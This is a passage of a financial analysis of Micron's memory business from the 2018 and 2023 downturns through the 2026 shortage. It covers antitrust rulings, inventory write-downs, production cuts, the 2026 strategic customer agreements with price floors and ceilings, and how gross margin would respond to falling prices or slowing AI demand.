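Judge Jeffrey White of the federal court for the Northern District of California dismissed the indirect buyers' claims in September 2019, and the buyers filed an amended complaint the next month, according to Micron's law firm, Simpson Thacher (2022). White ruled against them again in 2020. Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Micron, SK Hynix Win Antitrust Appeal Over DRAM Prices* (2022) reports that he found a conspiracy no more plausible than similar companies following parallel strategies in a concentrated market.

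The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld that ruling on 7 March 2022. The buyers' allegations did not show that the makers had agreed in advance to act alike, according to A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Antitrust Allegations In DRAM Pricing Case*. In May the court refused to reconsider, reports *Full 9th Circ. Won't Review Antitrust Suit Against Chipmakers* (2022) by O'Melveny, the law firm that represented Samsung. The direct buyers dropped their own appeal, according to *Making History*, the firm's list of cases it has won.

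These rulings decided only whether the complaint was strong enough to proceed, so they don't establish that the makers acted independently. Micron's figures offer some evidence against a conspiracy. Its DRAM volume grew by about 50% and then 20% in the two fiscal years, although a more competitive industry might have grown faster. The collapse in prices also suggests that any agreement was weak or short-lived. In September 2018, however, Micron told investors that the industry had become "more rational" and that it would keep its own wafer capacity flat. Each maker could have chosen that policy alone, but a group trying to limit supply would also want it.

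### 2018 beside 2026

| | 2018 boom | 2026 boom |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM price | 1.6 times its old level after two years | 3.8 times after one year |
| NAND price | fell in both years | 4.9 times after one year |
| Highest adjusted gross margin | 61.4% | 87.0% so far |
| Price as a multiple of cost at that margin | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Revenue in that quarter ($ billion) | 8.44 | 54.23 |
| Share of revenue from data centers | over a third, including graphics | 63% |

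The 2018 DRAM figure compares yearly averages, which smooth out highs and lows, while the 2026 figure compares single quarters. This exaggerates the difference somewhat, but prices clearly rose much further in 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes one view that the later boom is the "same cycle, except bigger amplitude".

Between the 2018 peak and fiscal Q4 2019, the ratio of price to cost fell by 44%, which halved Micron's gross margin. The same fall in the ratio from a margin of 87.0% would leave a margin of about 77%, still far above the 2018 record. But gross profit on the memory Micron sold in fiscal Q4 2026 would drop from $47 billion to $23 billion. Prices would have to fall by 81% relative to costs for the margin to return to 30.6%.

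Micron also depends more on data center buyers than it did in 2018, although the two data center shares are not strictly comparable because the earlier one includes graphics cards for gaming. A pause in data center construction would directly affect most of Micron's sales. Phone and PC makers are already buying less and would be unlikely to make up for the lost sales at current prices.

Micron's contracts may protect it better this time. In the 2018 downturn, customers could cut their purchases within a quarter or two. The strategic customer agreements that Micron signed in 2026 commit customers to set volumes for several years, so customers with too much memory would find it harder to stop buying if Micron enforces the agreements when prices fall.

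## The losses of 2023 and the recovery to 2025

Micron's next boom was smaller than the one in 2018, and the downturn after it was much worse. In the quarter to 2 June 2022, Micron had record revenue of $8.64 billion, GAAP net income of $2.63 billion and an adjusted gross margin of 47.4%, according to its *Multiple end-market and product revenue records reflect broad portfolio momentum* (2022). In the quarter ending nine months later, it lost $2.31 billion and its gross margin was far below zero.

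### The end of pandemic demand

PC sales had surged during the COVID-19 pandemic as people bought computers to work and study at home. In calendar 2022, PC sales fell by a high-teens percentage and phone sales fell by 10%, according to estimates in Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2022). Customers needed only a few percent more memory than in 2021, but supply grew at close to its long-term pace of roughly 15% a year for DRAM and over 20% for NAND. Unsold chips piled up at the makers, while customers used up their stocks before ordering more, as they had in 2018 and 2019.

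The quarterly figures come from Micron (2023), Micron's *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook* (2023), Micron's *Form 8-K* (2023) and the June 2022 release.

| | Revenue ($ billion) | Gross margin, adjusted | Net income, GAAP ($ billion) | Inventory at end ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal Q3 2022 | 8.64 | 47.4% | 2.63 | 5.6 |
| Fiscal Q4 2022 | 6.64 | 40.3% | 1.49 | 6.7 |
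| Fiscal Q1 2023 | 4.09 | 22.9% | −0.20 | 8.4 |
| **Fiscal Q2 2023** | **3.69** | **−31.4%** | **−2.31** | **8.1** |
| Fiscal Q3 2023 | 3.75 | −16.1% | −1.90 | 8.2 |
| Fiscal Q4 2023 | 4.01 | −9.1% | −1.43 | 8.4 |
| Fiscal Q1 2024 | 4.73 | 0.8% | −1.23 | 8.3 |

Micron's revenue fell 57% in three quarters, compared with 43% in the first three quarters of the previous downturn. The steepest drop came in fiscal Q1 2023, when DRAM shipments and prices each fell by more than 20%. Shipments recovered somewhat in fiscal Q2, but DRAM prices fell another 20% and NAND prices about 25%. Excluding the effect of write-downs, Micron then held 235 days of inventory, almost twice its target of 120.

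Micron's forecasts were too optimistic during the downturn. In June 2022 it forecast revenue of $7.2 billion, plus or minus $0.4 billion, and an adjusted gross margin of 42.5%, plus or minus 1.5 points. Both results fell below those ranges.

### How a gross margin can be negative

Gross margin is 1 − *c*/*p*, where *c* is the cost per bit and *p* is the price per bit, so it is negative when cost exceeds price. In fiscal Q2 2023, Micron recorded $1.31 in cost of goods sold for every dollar of revenue, a gross margin of −31%.

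Selling below cost can make sense because idling a factory doesn't eliminate its depreciation. Depreciation and amortization came to $7.8 billion in fiscal 2023, half of that year's revenue. Micron's operations brought in $1.6 billion of cash despite a net loss of $5.8 billion. But Micron also had to pay for new equipment, and its debt almost doubled over the year to $13.3 billion.

Underused factories raised Micron's cost of goods sold. Normally a factory's fixed costs become part of the recorded value of its chips and count as an expense only when the chips are sold. When production falls far below capacity, the company has to expense some of those costs immediately. Murphy, the chief financial officer, put the cost of underused factories at about $1.1 billion for fiscal 2023, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q4 2023 Micron Technology Inc Post Earnings Analyst Call* (2023). Micron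 expensed about $0.4 billion immediately and added the rest to the value of its inventory. By the end of the year, it had expensed about $0.3 billion of the amount in inventory through sales and $0.2 billion through write-downs.

Inventory write-downs contributed most to the loss in Micron's worst quarter, fiscal Q2 2023. Accounting rules require a company to value its inventory at cost or at what it expects to receive for it, whichever is lower. Expected prices had fallen below cost, so Micron reduced the value of its inventory by $1.43 billion, about 15%, and added that amount to its cost of goods sold. The chips were not obsolete, as Micron stressed in its *Fiscal Q2 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023).

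The write-down lowered the margin by 38.7 percentage points. Without it, the adjusted margin would have been 7.3%, and about three points of that came from an insurance payment that Micron counted as revenue. The memory Micron sold that quarter roughly covered its cost, and the loss was mostly on memory it had not yet sold.

### How a write-down later raises the margin

If a memory module costs $10 to make and the company expects to sell it for $7, it records a $3 loss immediately and values the module at $7. If it sells the module for $7 the next quarter, it reports zero gross profit instead of another loss. If the price has recovered to $9, it reports a $2 profit, even though the module sold for $1 less than it cost to make. In that case the two quarters total a $1 loss with or without the write-down, but the write-down makes the second quarter look better by putting a $3 loss in the first.

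Micron published both effects, so it is possible to remove them.

| | Write-down ($ billion) | Lower costs from selling written-down stock ($ billion) | Gross margin, adjusted | Gross margin without either effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal Q2 2023 | 1.43 | – | −31.4% | 7.3% |
| Fiscal Q3 2023 | 0.40 | 0.28 | −16.1% | −12.9% |
| Fiscal Q4 2023 | – | 0.56 | −9.1% | **−23.2%** |
| Fiscal Q1 2024 | – | 0.61 | 0.8% | −12.0% |

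The reported margin improved in every quarter after fiscal Q2 2023, but the margin on the memory Micron was selling kept falling until fiscal Q4 because prices were falling. In fiscal Q4 2023, DRAM prices fell by a high-single-digit percentage and NAND prices by a mid-teens percentage. Murphy had warned analysts in March that he expected the margin without write-downs to fall from 7.3% to −7.5% in one quarter, according to AllMind's *Q2 2023 Micron Technology Inc Post Earnings Analyst Call* (2023).

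Micron's return to a barely positive margin in fiscal Q1 2024 also depended on the write-downs, which added 13 points.

### The production and investment cuts

Micron began cutting early. In September 2022 it planned to spend nearly 50% less on wafer-making equipment in the coming year, according to Micron's *Record revenue year in mobile, auto, industrial, and networking markets* (2022). Its total net capital spending fell 41% in fiscal 2023, from $12.0 billion to $7.0 billion. It had cut the number of wafers it started by about 20% by December 2022, 25% by March 2023 and almost 30% by June. It also delayed newer manufacturing processes, suspended share buybacks and set out to cut its workforce by about 15%.

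SK Hynix decided to cut its 2023 investment by more than half. Samsung held out longer, refusing to cut output artificially and planning to spend about as much as the 53.1 trillion won it had invested in 2022 (*Samsung Elec Q1 profit likely plunged 96% as chip glut slashes prices*, 2023). On 7 April 2023, it announced a "meaningful" cut in memory production after its chip business made its first quarterly loss in more than a decade (Kim and Hwang, *Samsung's chip output cut*, 2023). But Samsung kept investing in infrastructure, so production cuts were more uniform across the industry than investment cuts.

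### Did the cuts prepare the 2026 shortage?

In September 2023, Micron said it had moved some machines to newer processes rather than leave them idle. These processes need more steps per wafer, so the same machines could handle fewer wafers and the factories permanently lost capacity. In Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023), Mehrotra expected wafer starts to stay "significantly below 2022 levels for the foreseeable future" and assumed a similar reduction across the industry. Micron's executives told analysts that adding the capacity back would take new investment, which only higher prices and margins could justify. Supply would therefore take a long time to catch up with any rise in demand.

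Micron's bit output did not fall as much as its wafer count, because its 1-beta DRAM process packed over 35% more bits into the same area than the previous process. A complete move to 1-beta on 30% fewer wafers would have reduced output by only about 5% (0.70 × 1.35 ≈ 0.95). That was still 30% less memory than Micron would have made by upgrading with the original number of wafers.

The timing suggests that the cuts produced an ordinary recovery but were not enough to cause a shortage. In the quarter to May 2025, about two years after the deepest cuts, Micron's adjusted gross margin was 39.0%, still lower than in the first quarter of the 2022 downturn. Prices rose sharply only after data center demand jumped in the second half of 2025, and by then Micron's annual capital spending was above its 2022 level.

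Based on a rough calculation using the elasticity of demand estimated from the 2026 price rise (0.33 to 0.57), 10% more memory in the summer of 2026 would have lowered prices by 15% to 25% and Micron's gross margin from 87% to about 83–85%. Bringing the margin down to the 2018 record of 61% would have taken 43% to 86% more memory. Reversing a 30% cut in wafer starts adds 43%, the low end of that range, but the cuts could account for that much only if every maker had cut as deeply as Micron and none had rebuilt capacity since.

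The cuts probably made the shortage worse and certainly left the industry with little spare capacity. The surge in demand was the larger cause.

### The recovery and the part HBM played

| | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ billion) | 30.76 | 15.54 | 25.11 | 37.38 |
| Cost of goods sold, GAAP ($ billion) | 16.86 | 16.96 | 19.50 | 22.51 |
| **Gross margin, adjusted** | **45.9%** | **−7.7%** | **23.7%** | **40.9%** |
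| Net income, GAAP ($ billion) | 8.69 | −5.83 | 0.78 | 8.54 |
| Net capital spending ($ billion) | 11.98 | 7.01 | 8.12 | 13.80 |

Revenue halved in fiscal 2023 while the cost of goods sold hardly moved, the reverse of what happened in fiscal 2026.

Earlier inventory write-downs made Micron's recovery in fiscal 2024 look stronger than it was. Micron entered the year with about $1 billion of write-downs that had yet to lower its reported costs, and it expected the full benefit by the end of fiscal Q2. That amount equals about four percentage points of the year's 23.7% gross margin and is more than the year's net income. Revenue reached a record in fiscal 2025, but the gross margin of 40.9% was still five points below that of fiscal 2022.

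Micron spared HBM from the cuts. For fiscal 2024 it planned to double its spending on assembly and testing, mostly for HBM3E, while spending less on wafer-making equipment. In fiscal Q4 2025, HBM brought in nearly $2 billion, about 17% of revenue, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). HBM, high-capacity server modules and low-power server DRAM together brought in $10 billion in revenue in fiscal 2025, more than five times as much as the year before, so they accounted for about two-thirds of Micron's revenue growth.

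Data center products were more profitable than the rest of what Micron sold. They made up 56% of revenue in fiscal 2025 and had a gross margin of 52%, which implies a margin of about 27% on everything else.

HBM helped the rest of the DRAM business by using wafers that would otherwise have made ordinary chips. Micron credited tight DRAM supply and its HBM business for better profits on its other DRAM. The mobile and client unit, which sells no HBM, raised its gross margin from 24% to 36% between fiscal Q3 and Q4 2025, helped by higher prices and a better product mix. NAND recovered more slowly. Its revenue grew 18% in fiscal 2025, compared with 62% for DRAM, and its fourth-quarter revenue was 5% lower than a year earlier.

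### 2023 and 2026 on one scale

The ratio of price to cost, 1/(1 − margin), allows a direct comparison of the lowest and highest margins. The last column uses each ratio to calculate the price of a module that costs $10 to make.

| | Gross margin, adjusted | Price as a multiple of cost | Price of a $10 module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal Q2 2023, as reported | −31.4% | 0.76 | $7.60 |
| Fiscal Q4 2023, without write-down effects | −23.2% | 0.81 | $8.10 |
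| Fiscal Q4 2025 | 45.7% | 1.8 | $18.40 |
| Fiscal Q4 2026 | 87.0% | 7.7 | $76.90 |

The −23.2% margin is the fairer low point, because the reported −31.4% includes losses on memory that Micron had not yet sold. From that low, the ratio of price to cost rose about 9.5-fold in three years, or slightly more than three doublings. The first doubling raises the margin from −23% to 38%, the second to 69% and the third to 85%.

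Micron increased its revenue with largely the same factories, and its new plant in Idaho had not yet produced a wafer. Quarterly revenue rose 13.5-fold between fiscal Q4 2023 and fiscal Q4 2026, while the cost of goods sold rose only about 43%, after adding back the amount by which write-downs had reduced the 2023 figure. Revenue per dollar of cost therefore rose about 9.5-fold. The price of any given chip rose less than that, because newer processes lowered the cost per bit.

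The ratio fell by 57% in five quarters, from 1.9 in fiscal Q3 2022 to 0.81. The same percentage fall from the 2026 high would leave a gross margin of about 70%, but would cut gross profit on the same quantity of memory from $47 billion to $16 billion a quarter. Prices could fall further than that, because in 2023 they kept falling until they were below the full cost of production, and in 2026 they were much further above it.

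## What could hold the margin up or bring it down

The strategic customer agreements Micron began signing in 2026 are its main new protection against a collapse like those that followed earlier peaks. So far they cover a little over a third of the revenue it expects through 2030. The rest still depends on the balance between supply from new factories and AI demand.

### How the agreements work

A customer typically promises to buy set volumes of DRAM and NAND from 2026 through 2030, although car industry customers generally sign for three years. The contracts are "take-or-pay", so the customer must pay even if it doesn't take the memory.

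The largest agreements also have a price ceiling and a price floor, according to Micron's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026), a transcript of the company's June call. For existing products, the ceiling is the market price in the second quarter of calendar 2026. At the floor price, Micron's gross margin would be "well above our peak quarterly margins in any past cycle", the highest of which was 61.4% in 2018. Several agreements that bring in less revenue have fixed prices or no price limits.

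Micron hasn't published the floor prices. On the June call, Krish Sankar, an analyst at TD Cowen, estimated that a 64-gigabyte server module then priced at $1,500 would sell for about $700 at the 2018 margin. Chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra replied that margins at the floor would be "well beyond" past highs. If Sankar's estimate is right, the floor for that module is above $700, so it would take effect before the market price fell 53%.

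鲍奕龙 reports the September figures in the table below.

| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements signed | 16 | 26 |
| Minimum contracted revenue | about $100 billion | about $150 billion |
| Customers' deposits and guarantees | $22 billion | $32 billion |
| Share of Micron's revenue covered | about 25% | over 35% (expected through 2030) |

The June agreements covered about 20% of Micron's DRAM volume and a third of its NAND volume. Four were with very large customers, three with medium-sized ones and nine with smaller companies in the car industry. Fortune (2026) describes the four largest customers as hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies, but Mehrotra said only that the large customers included data center companies. Some of the agreements signed since then run to 2031, and Micron wants the program to eventually cover at least half of its revenue.

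### How much revenue Micron can count on

The $100 billion was the minimum revenue Micron could enforce under its contracts (S&P Global, 2026). Micron calculates it from the smallest committed volumes and lowest allowed prices, and expects to earn much more. The figure covered 14 of the 16 agreements.

Timothy Arcuri of UBS pointed out on the call that $100 billion over five years was only about $20 billion a year, far below Micron's current revenue. The September total of $150 billion comes to about $35 billion a year through the end of 2030. That is still only 14% of the annual rate implied by Micron's forecast for fiscal Q1 2027, but it is almost as much as Micron's entire revenue in fiscal 2025.

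The contracts could therefore prevent a repeat of the 2023 losses without keeping the margin near 87%. Suppose Micron sold the contracts' minimum of $35 billion a year at a 61.4% gross margin, and sold everything else for 81% of what it cost to make, the worst ratio of 2023. At the production costs implied by its latest guidance, its overall gross margin would be about 34%, compared with a low of −23% in 2023, excluding the effects of write-downs.

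Customers have also committed to buy more than 75% of Micron's output for 2027, and most negotiations are now about 2028. The strategic agreements cover a much smaller share, so many of these commitments must come from other contracts. The commitments protect Micron's margin only if the contracts also limit how far the price can fall.

### If a customer wants to leave

Micron's older long-term contracts typically left price and quantity open to renegotiation. The new ones are binding, but nobody has tested them in a glut. If the market price fell well below the contracts' price floor, customers would pay more for memory than their competitors without contracts.

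The deposits give customers a reason to stay, although their exact legal role is unclear. Fortune reports that customers who back out of the agreements lose their deposits. In June, Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked whether Micron could take the cash if a customer canceled. Chief financial officer Mark Murphy did not confirm that it could. He said the deposits were not prepayments and called them "a reflection of our shared commitment to perform under these agreements".

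Even if Micron could keep the deposits when a customer broke its contract, they would not cover its loss after a steep fall in prices. The $32 billion of deposits and guarantees equals about 21% of the minimum contracted revenue, or about $150 for a module with a floor price of $700. If the market price fell to $600, a customer would save $100 a module by breaking the contract but lose the $150. If it fell to $400, the customer would save $300 and come out ahead, unless Micron could also enforce the rest of the contract.

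This protection should grow at first, because Micron will return most of the cash in the second half of each contract. If customers had bought half the minimum by the halfway point and Micron still held all the deposits, the deposits would equal about 43% of the remaining minimum purchases.

If Micron sued a large customer, it could lose that company's business after the contract ends. The two sides might instead agree on a lower price in exchange for more volume or a longer term. Micron would then keep the customer but lose some of the margin that the floor was supposed to guarantee. If a customer went bankrupt, Micron would receive only what creditors could recover. Bankruptcy seems less likely among the largest cloud companies than among smaller customers.

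Micron can spend the deposits as it likes in the meantime. Fortune reported in June that Micron had collected $18 billion in cash, but Murphy told analysts that only about $0.5 billion had arrived by the end of May and that he expected about $10 billion more in fiscal Q4. By 3 September, Micron's long-term liabilities under customer contracts had reached $12.9 billion, according to Cailian Press (财联社).

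Murphy also said the deposits would count as financing and would not affect free cash flow. The fiscal Q4 figures support this, since Micron's cash and investments grew by $43.3 billion, about $10 billion more than its free cash flow, even though it also paid down some debt. The deposits are therefore unlikely to explain that quarter's high operating cash flow, despite the similar amounts.

### The cost of the price ceiling

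Mehrotra told analysts that Micron's fiscal Q3 results, with an adjusted gross margin of 84.9%, and its fiscal Q4 forecast of 86% both reflected prices in the second quarter of calendar 2026. Micron can therefore earn a margin much above about 86% on existing products sold at the ceiling price only if its costs fall.

The price ceilings limit gross profit more than they limit the company-wide margin. Once all the planned agreements are in place, Micron expects about 40% of its revenue to come from contracts with fixed prices or with ceilings close to mid-2026 levels. Suppose Micron starts with $100 of revenue and $14 of costs, and market prices then rise by 50%. Without ceilings, revenue would be $150 and the margin 90.7%. With ceilings on 40% of sales, revenue would be $130 and the margin 89.2%. Micron would give up about 1.5 points of margin, but $20 of the extra $50 in gross profit.

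The price ceiling would reduce Micron's margin more if costs rose. Micron expects its average DRAM cost per bit to rise in the coming years, because new products such as DDR6 and later generations of HBM cost more per bit and new factories are expensive to start up. If costs rose 10% and 40% of sales had a fixed price, Micron would have to charge about 17% more for everything else to keep the same margin. However, the agreements let Micron negotiate higher prices for new products, so the mid-2026 ceilings should matter less as customers replace older types of memory.

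The price ceilings may also be part of the reason Micron expects its gross margin to dip to 86.25%. Prices kept rising in fiscal Q4, so some customers may have paid more over the summer than their new contracts allow. If 25% of Micron's sales moved to prices 15% lower, its margin would fall from 87.0% to about 86.5%. Micron hasn't given this explanation, and the agreements may be taking effect too gradually to move that much of its sales in one quarter.

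### What a fall in prices would do

The next table shows how Micron's fiscal Q4 2026 results would change if prices fell by different amounts while volume and cost per bit stayed the same. It leaves out any protection from contracts.

| Fall in average price | Revenue ($ billion) | Gross margin | Gross profit ($ billion) | Change in gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 87% | 47.2 | – |
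| 25% | 40.7 | 83% | 33.6 | −29% |
| 50% | 27.1 | 74% | 20.1 | −57% |
| Two-thirds | 18.1 | 61% | 11.0 | −77% |
| 87% | 7.1 | 0% | 0 | −100% |

A 25% fall in prices would lower the gross margin by only four percentage points, leaving it higher than in any quarter before the spring of 2026. But it would cut quarterly gross profit by $13.6 billion, more than Micron's total revenue in any quarter of fiscal 2025. At a margin of 87%, each 1% fall in price reduces gross profit by about 1.15%.

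If prices fell by two-thirds, Micron's gross margin would return to its 2018 record. Micron now sells far more memory, so its quarterly gross profit would still be about twice the $5.2 billion it made in that record quarter. But that profit would be less than the $12.5 billion a quarter that Micron plans to spend on factories and equipment in the first half of fiscal 2027.

Price floors would help only in a severe downturn. If they covered 35% of sales and took effect once prices had halved, they would make no difference when prices fell by 25% or 50%. If market prices fell by two-thirds, the same floors would raise gross profit from $11.0 billion to $14.2 billion and the margin from 61% to 67%. Gross profit would still be 70% lower than in fiscal Q4 2026.

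The ceilings can give Micron some protection earlier in a price decline. A customer that pays a ceiling price of $1,500 while the market price is $1,800 still pays $1,500 if the market price drops to $1,600. Micron loses nothing on that contract until the market price falls below $1,500.

### Micron's case for a longer shortage

Micron expects a tighter market in calendar 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. In September, Mehrotra said he could not tell when supply would catch up with demand, Slashdot reported. He had said much the same in June, but he then still expected supply to improve gradually in 2028.

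Micron expects the industry's DRAM and NAND shipments to grow by a percentage in the low to mid-20s in each of the next two years, which would make them roughly 50% higher in 2028 than in 2026. It is therefore predicting that demand will grow even faster than supply, which is itself growing fairly rapidly.

Micron's argument rests partly on limits to how fast supply can grow. It describes permits, electricity and skilled construction labor as constraints on new factories. Each new manufacturing process also increases the number of bits per wafer by less than the last one did. Some companies are using cleanroom space meant for NAND to make DRAM, which holds back NAND supply. Micron also expects demand for HBM, which uses a lot of wafers, to grow faster than demand for conventional DRAM until 2028.

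Micron gave these dates for its own projects in June.

| Site | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, packaging plant | Significant HBM packaging capacity | First half of 2027 |
| Tongluo, Taiwan, existing factory | Significant product shipments | Mid-2027 |
| Idaho, first new factory | First wafers | Mid-2027 |
| Idaho, second new factory | First wafers | Late 2028 |

Micron bought the Tongluo site with a factory already on it, and brought the shipment date forward by about a quarter. It is adding a second cleanroom of similar size there. In January 2026 it also began building the first of several factories in New York. Murphy expects significant additional volume from mid-2027, growing into 2028. Because so little of this capacity can arrive before mid-2027, Micron's forecast for the first half of that year is safer than its forecast for 2028.

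The agreements are evidence that customers expect the shortage to last. A company that expected memory to become cheap soon would have little reason to hand over billions of dollars and promise to buy for five years. But customers also sign such contracts because they fear being left without supply, and the same fear led many of them to buy too much in 2018. Micron benefits when customers believe memory will stay scarce, because they are then more willing to accept its terms.

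Micron's forecasts for demand beyond data centers are more speculative. Mehrotra said in September that highly automated cars typically carry more than 200 gigabytes of memory, about ten times as much as today's partly automated ones, and that humanoid robots should need a similar amount. A million of these cars would use about as much DRAM as 17 million phones with 12 gigabytes each. Micron expects this demand to become important toward the end of the decade, too late to make up for a weak market in 2027 or 2028.

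### How high margins lead to new factories

Skeptics argue first that profits this high encourage investment in new factories. Micron's gross profit in fiscal Q4 2026 equaled 84% of the $56.4 billion book value it reported for all its property, plant and equipment at the end of May. Replacing those factories would cost more than their book value, but returns anywhere near this level would still be a strong reason to build.

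Micron plans to spend about $25 billion on factories and equipment in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second half, for a total of over $50 billion, compared with $27.4 billion in fiscal 2026 and $13.8 billion in fiscal 2025. In June, S&P Global saw Micron's plan to spend about $27 billion in fiscal 2026 as a sign of "more disciplined pacing", but by September the company was planning to spend almost that much in six months.

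If revenue in fiscal Q2 2027 matches the forecast for Q1, the $25 billion of spending will be about 20% of revenue, compared with 37% in fiscal 2025. But revenue is high mainly because prices are high, and if prices halved, the same spending would be about 40% of revenue.

Micron has some room to adjust its expansion. Most of the spending increase is for construction, and a company can finish a building and delay buying the machines for it. Mehrotra has promised to adjust supply plans to market conditions, and Micron cut investment quickly in 2022. But an empty cleanroom costs money, and competitors may keep adding machines while Micron waits.

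A large memory maker gains little by expanding faster than the market, but it must grow with the market to keep its share. If every maker builds for the demand Micron predicts and it arrives two years late, they will all have too much capacity at once. This can happen even if no maker is reckless, because factories take years to build while customers can change their plans within a quarter or two.

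Smaller makers have more to gain, and the most important is probably China's ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which The Next Web described as expanding aggressively. ChangXin and the other makers outside the big three supply only about 10% of the world's DRAM, so if they doubled their output and nothing else changed, total supply would rise by about 10%. At the elasticity of demand estimated from the 2026 price rise, that would lower Micron's margin to between 83% and 85%, if its NAND prices fell as much as its DRAM prices.

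That would hurt Micron's profits but not end the boom. Doubling output would also take time, and demand would probably grow meanwhile. It would probably first affect the 90% gross margin of Micron's mobile and client unit. Data center customers would benefit indirectly if the large makers responded by moving wafers from phone memory to server memory.

### Dependence on AI spending

A pause in AI spending could hurt Micron more than ChangXin could. Micron gets most of its revenue from data centers and about half from ten customers, so a decision by a few cloud companies to build less would affect it quickly.

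A collapse in data center demand would also weaken the protection that the agreements offer. Their price floors would be worth most to Micron then, but its largest customers would have the most reason to renegotiate them.

The next table shows how much Micron's margin depends on continued growth in demand. It assumes that the industry and Micron each ship 23% more memory in a year and that Micron's cost per bit stays constant. The ranges come from the same elasticity estimate of 0.33 to 0.57, and the changes are relative to fiscal Q4 2026.

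| Change in the amount customers would buy at fiscal Q4 prices | Change in price | Gross margin | Change in gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30% | +10% to +18% | 88–89% | +37% to +49% |
| +10% | −18% to −29% | 82–84% | −2% to −18% |
| None | −30% to −47% | 76–81% | −20% to −43% |
| −20% | −53% to −73% | 52–72% | −52% to −80% |

Demand has to grow by 23% to keep prices level. If it stops growing for a year, prices could fall by almost half, even though customers would still be buying AI servers at the same rate. Micron's position is therefore more fragile than its order book suggests, because high prices depend on AI construction growing rapidly, not just staying at a high level.

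These estimates are rough and probably too pessimistic about the first few months of a slowdown. Micron says customers want more memory than it can supply even at current prices, so unfilled orders would absorb some of the extra output. Demand may also be more elastic over a full year, because customers have more time to change their designs, and that would make price swings smaller. However, the estimates leave out stockpiles. If customers have bought more than they need, they could cut orders by more than 20% without using any less memory.

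Recent growth has been fast enough to support Micron's case. In June the company expected data centers to receive more than twice as many bits of DRAM and NAND in calendar 2026 as two years earlier, or growth of over 40% a year. But even that rate might not keep up with supply if other customers' demand stays flat. For example, if data centers use half of all memory and their demand grows 40%, total demand grows 20%, slightly less than the growth in supply Micron expects.

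Lower prices would bring some buyers back. Micron reported in June that companies were putting less memory in each server than it had expected, to spread the scarce supply over more machines. It also expects people who have put off replacing phones and PCs to buy them eventually. Both groups could use more memory if it became cheaper, which would slow a fall in prices but is unlikely to stop one at today's level, since high prices are part of the reason they are buying less.

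### Prices in the autumn of 2026

Micron's forecast for the quarter from 4 September to 3 December suggests that price increases have slowed sharply. Its guidance for revenue and gross margin implies that the ratio of price to cost will fall by about 5%. If the cost per bit rises 10%, prices would rise about 4% and weekly shipments about 17%. If the cost per bit rises 20%, prices would rise about 13% and weekly shipments about 8%. Prices would match the 21% average rise of fiscal Q4 only if the cost per bit rose 28% in a single quarter.

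Slower price increases are consistent with Murphy's comments, and prices would still be rising. Micron underestimated prices in every quarter of fiscal 2026, so the actual increase may be larger. Its December results should include the changes in average selling prices and bit shipments, which will show how much of the quarter's growth came from each.
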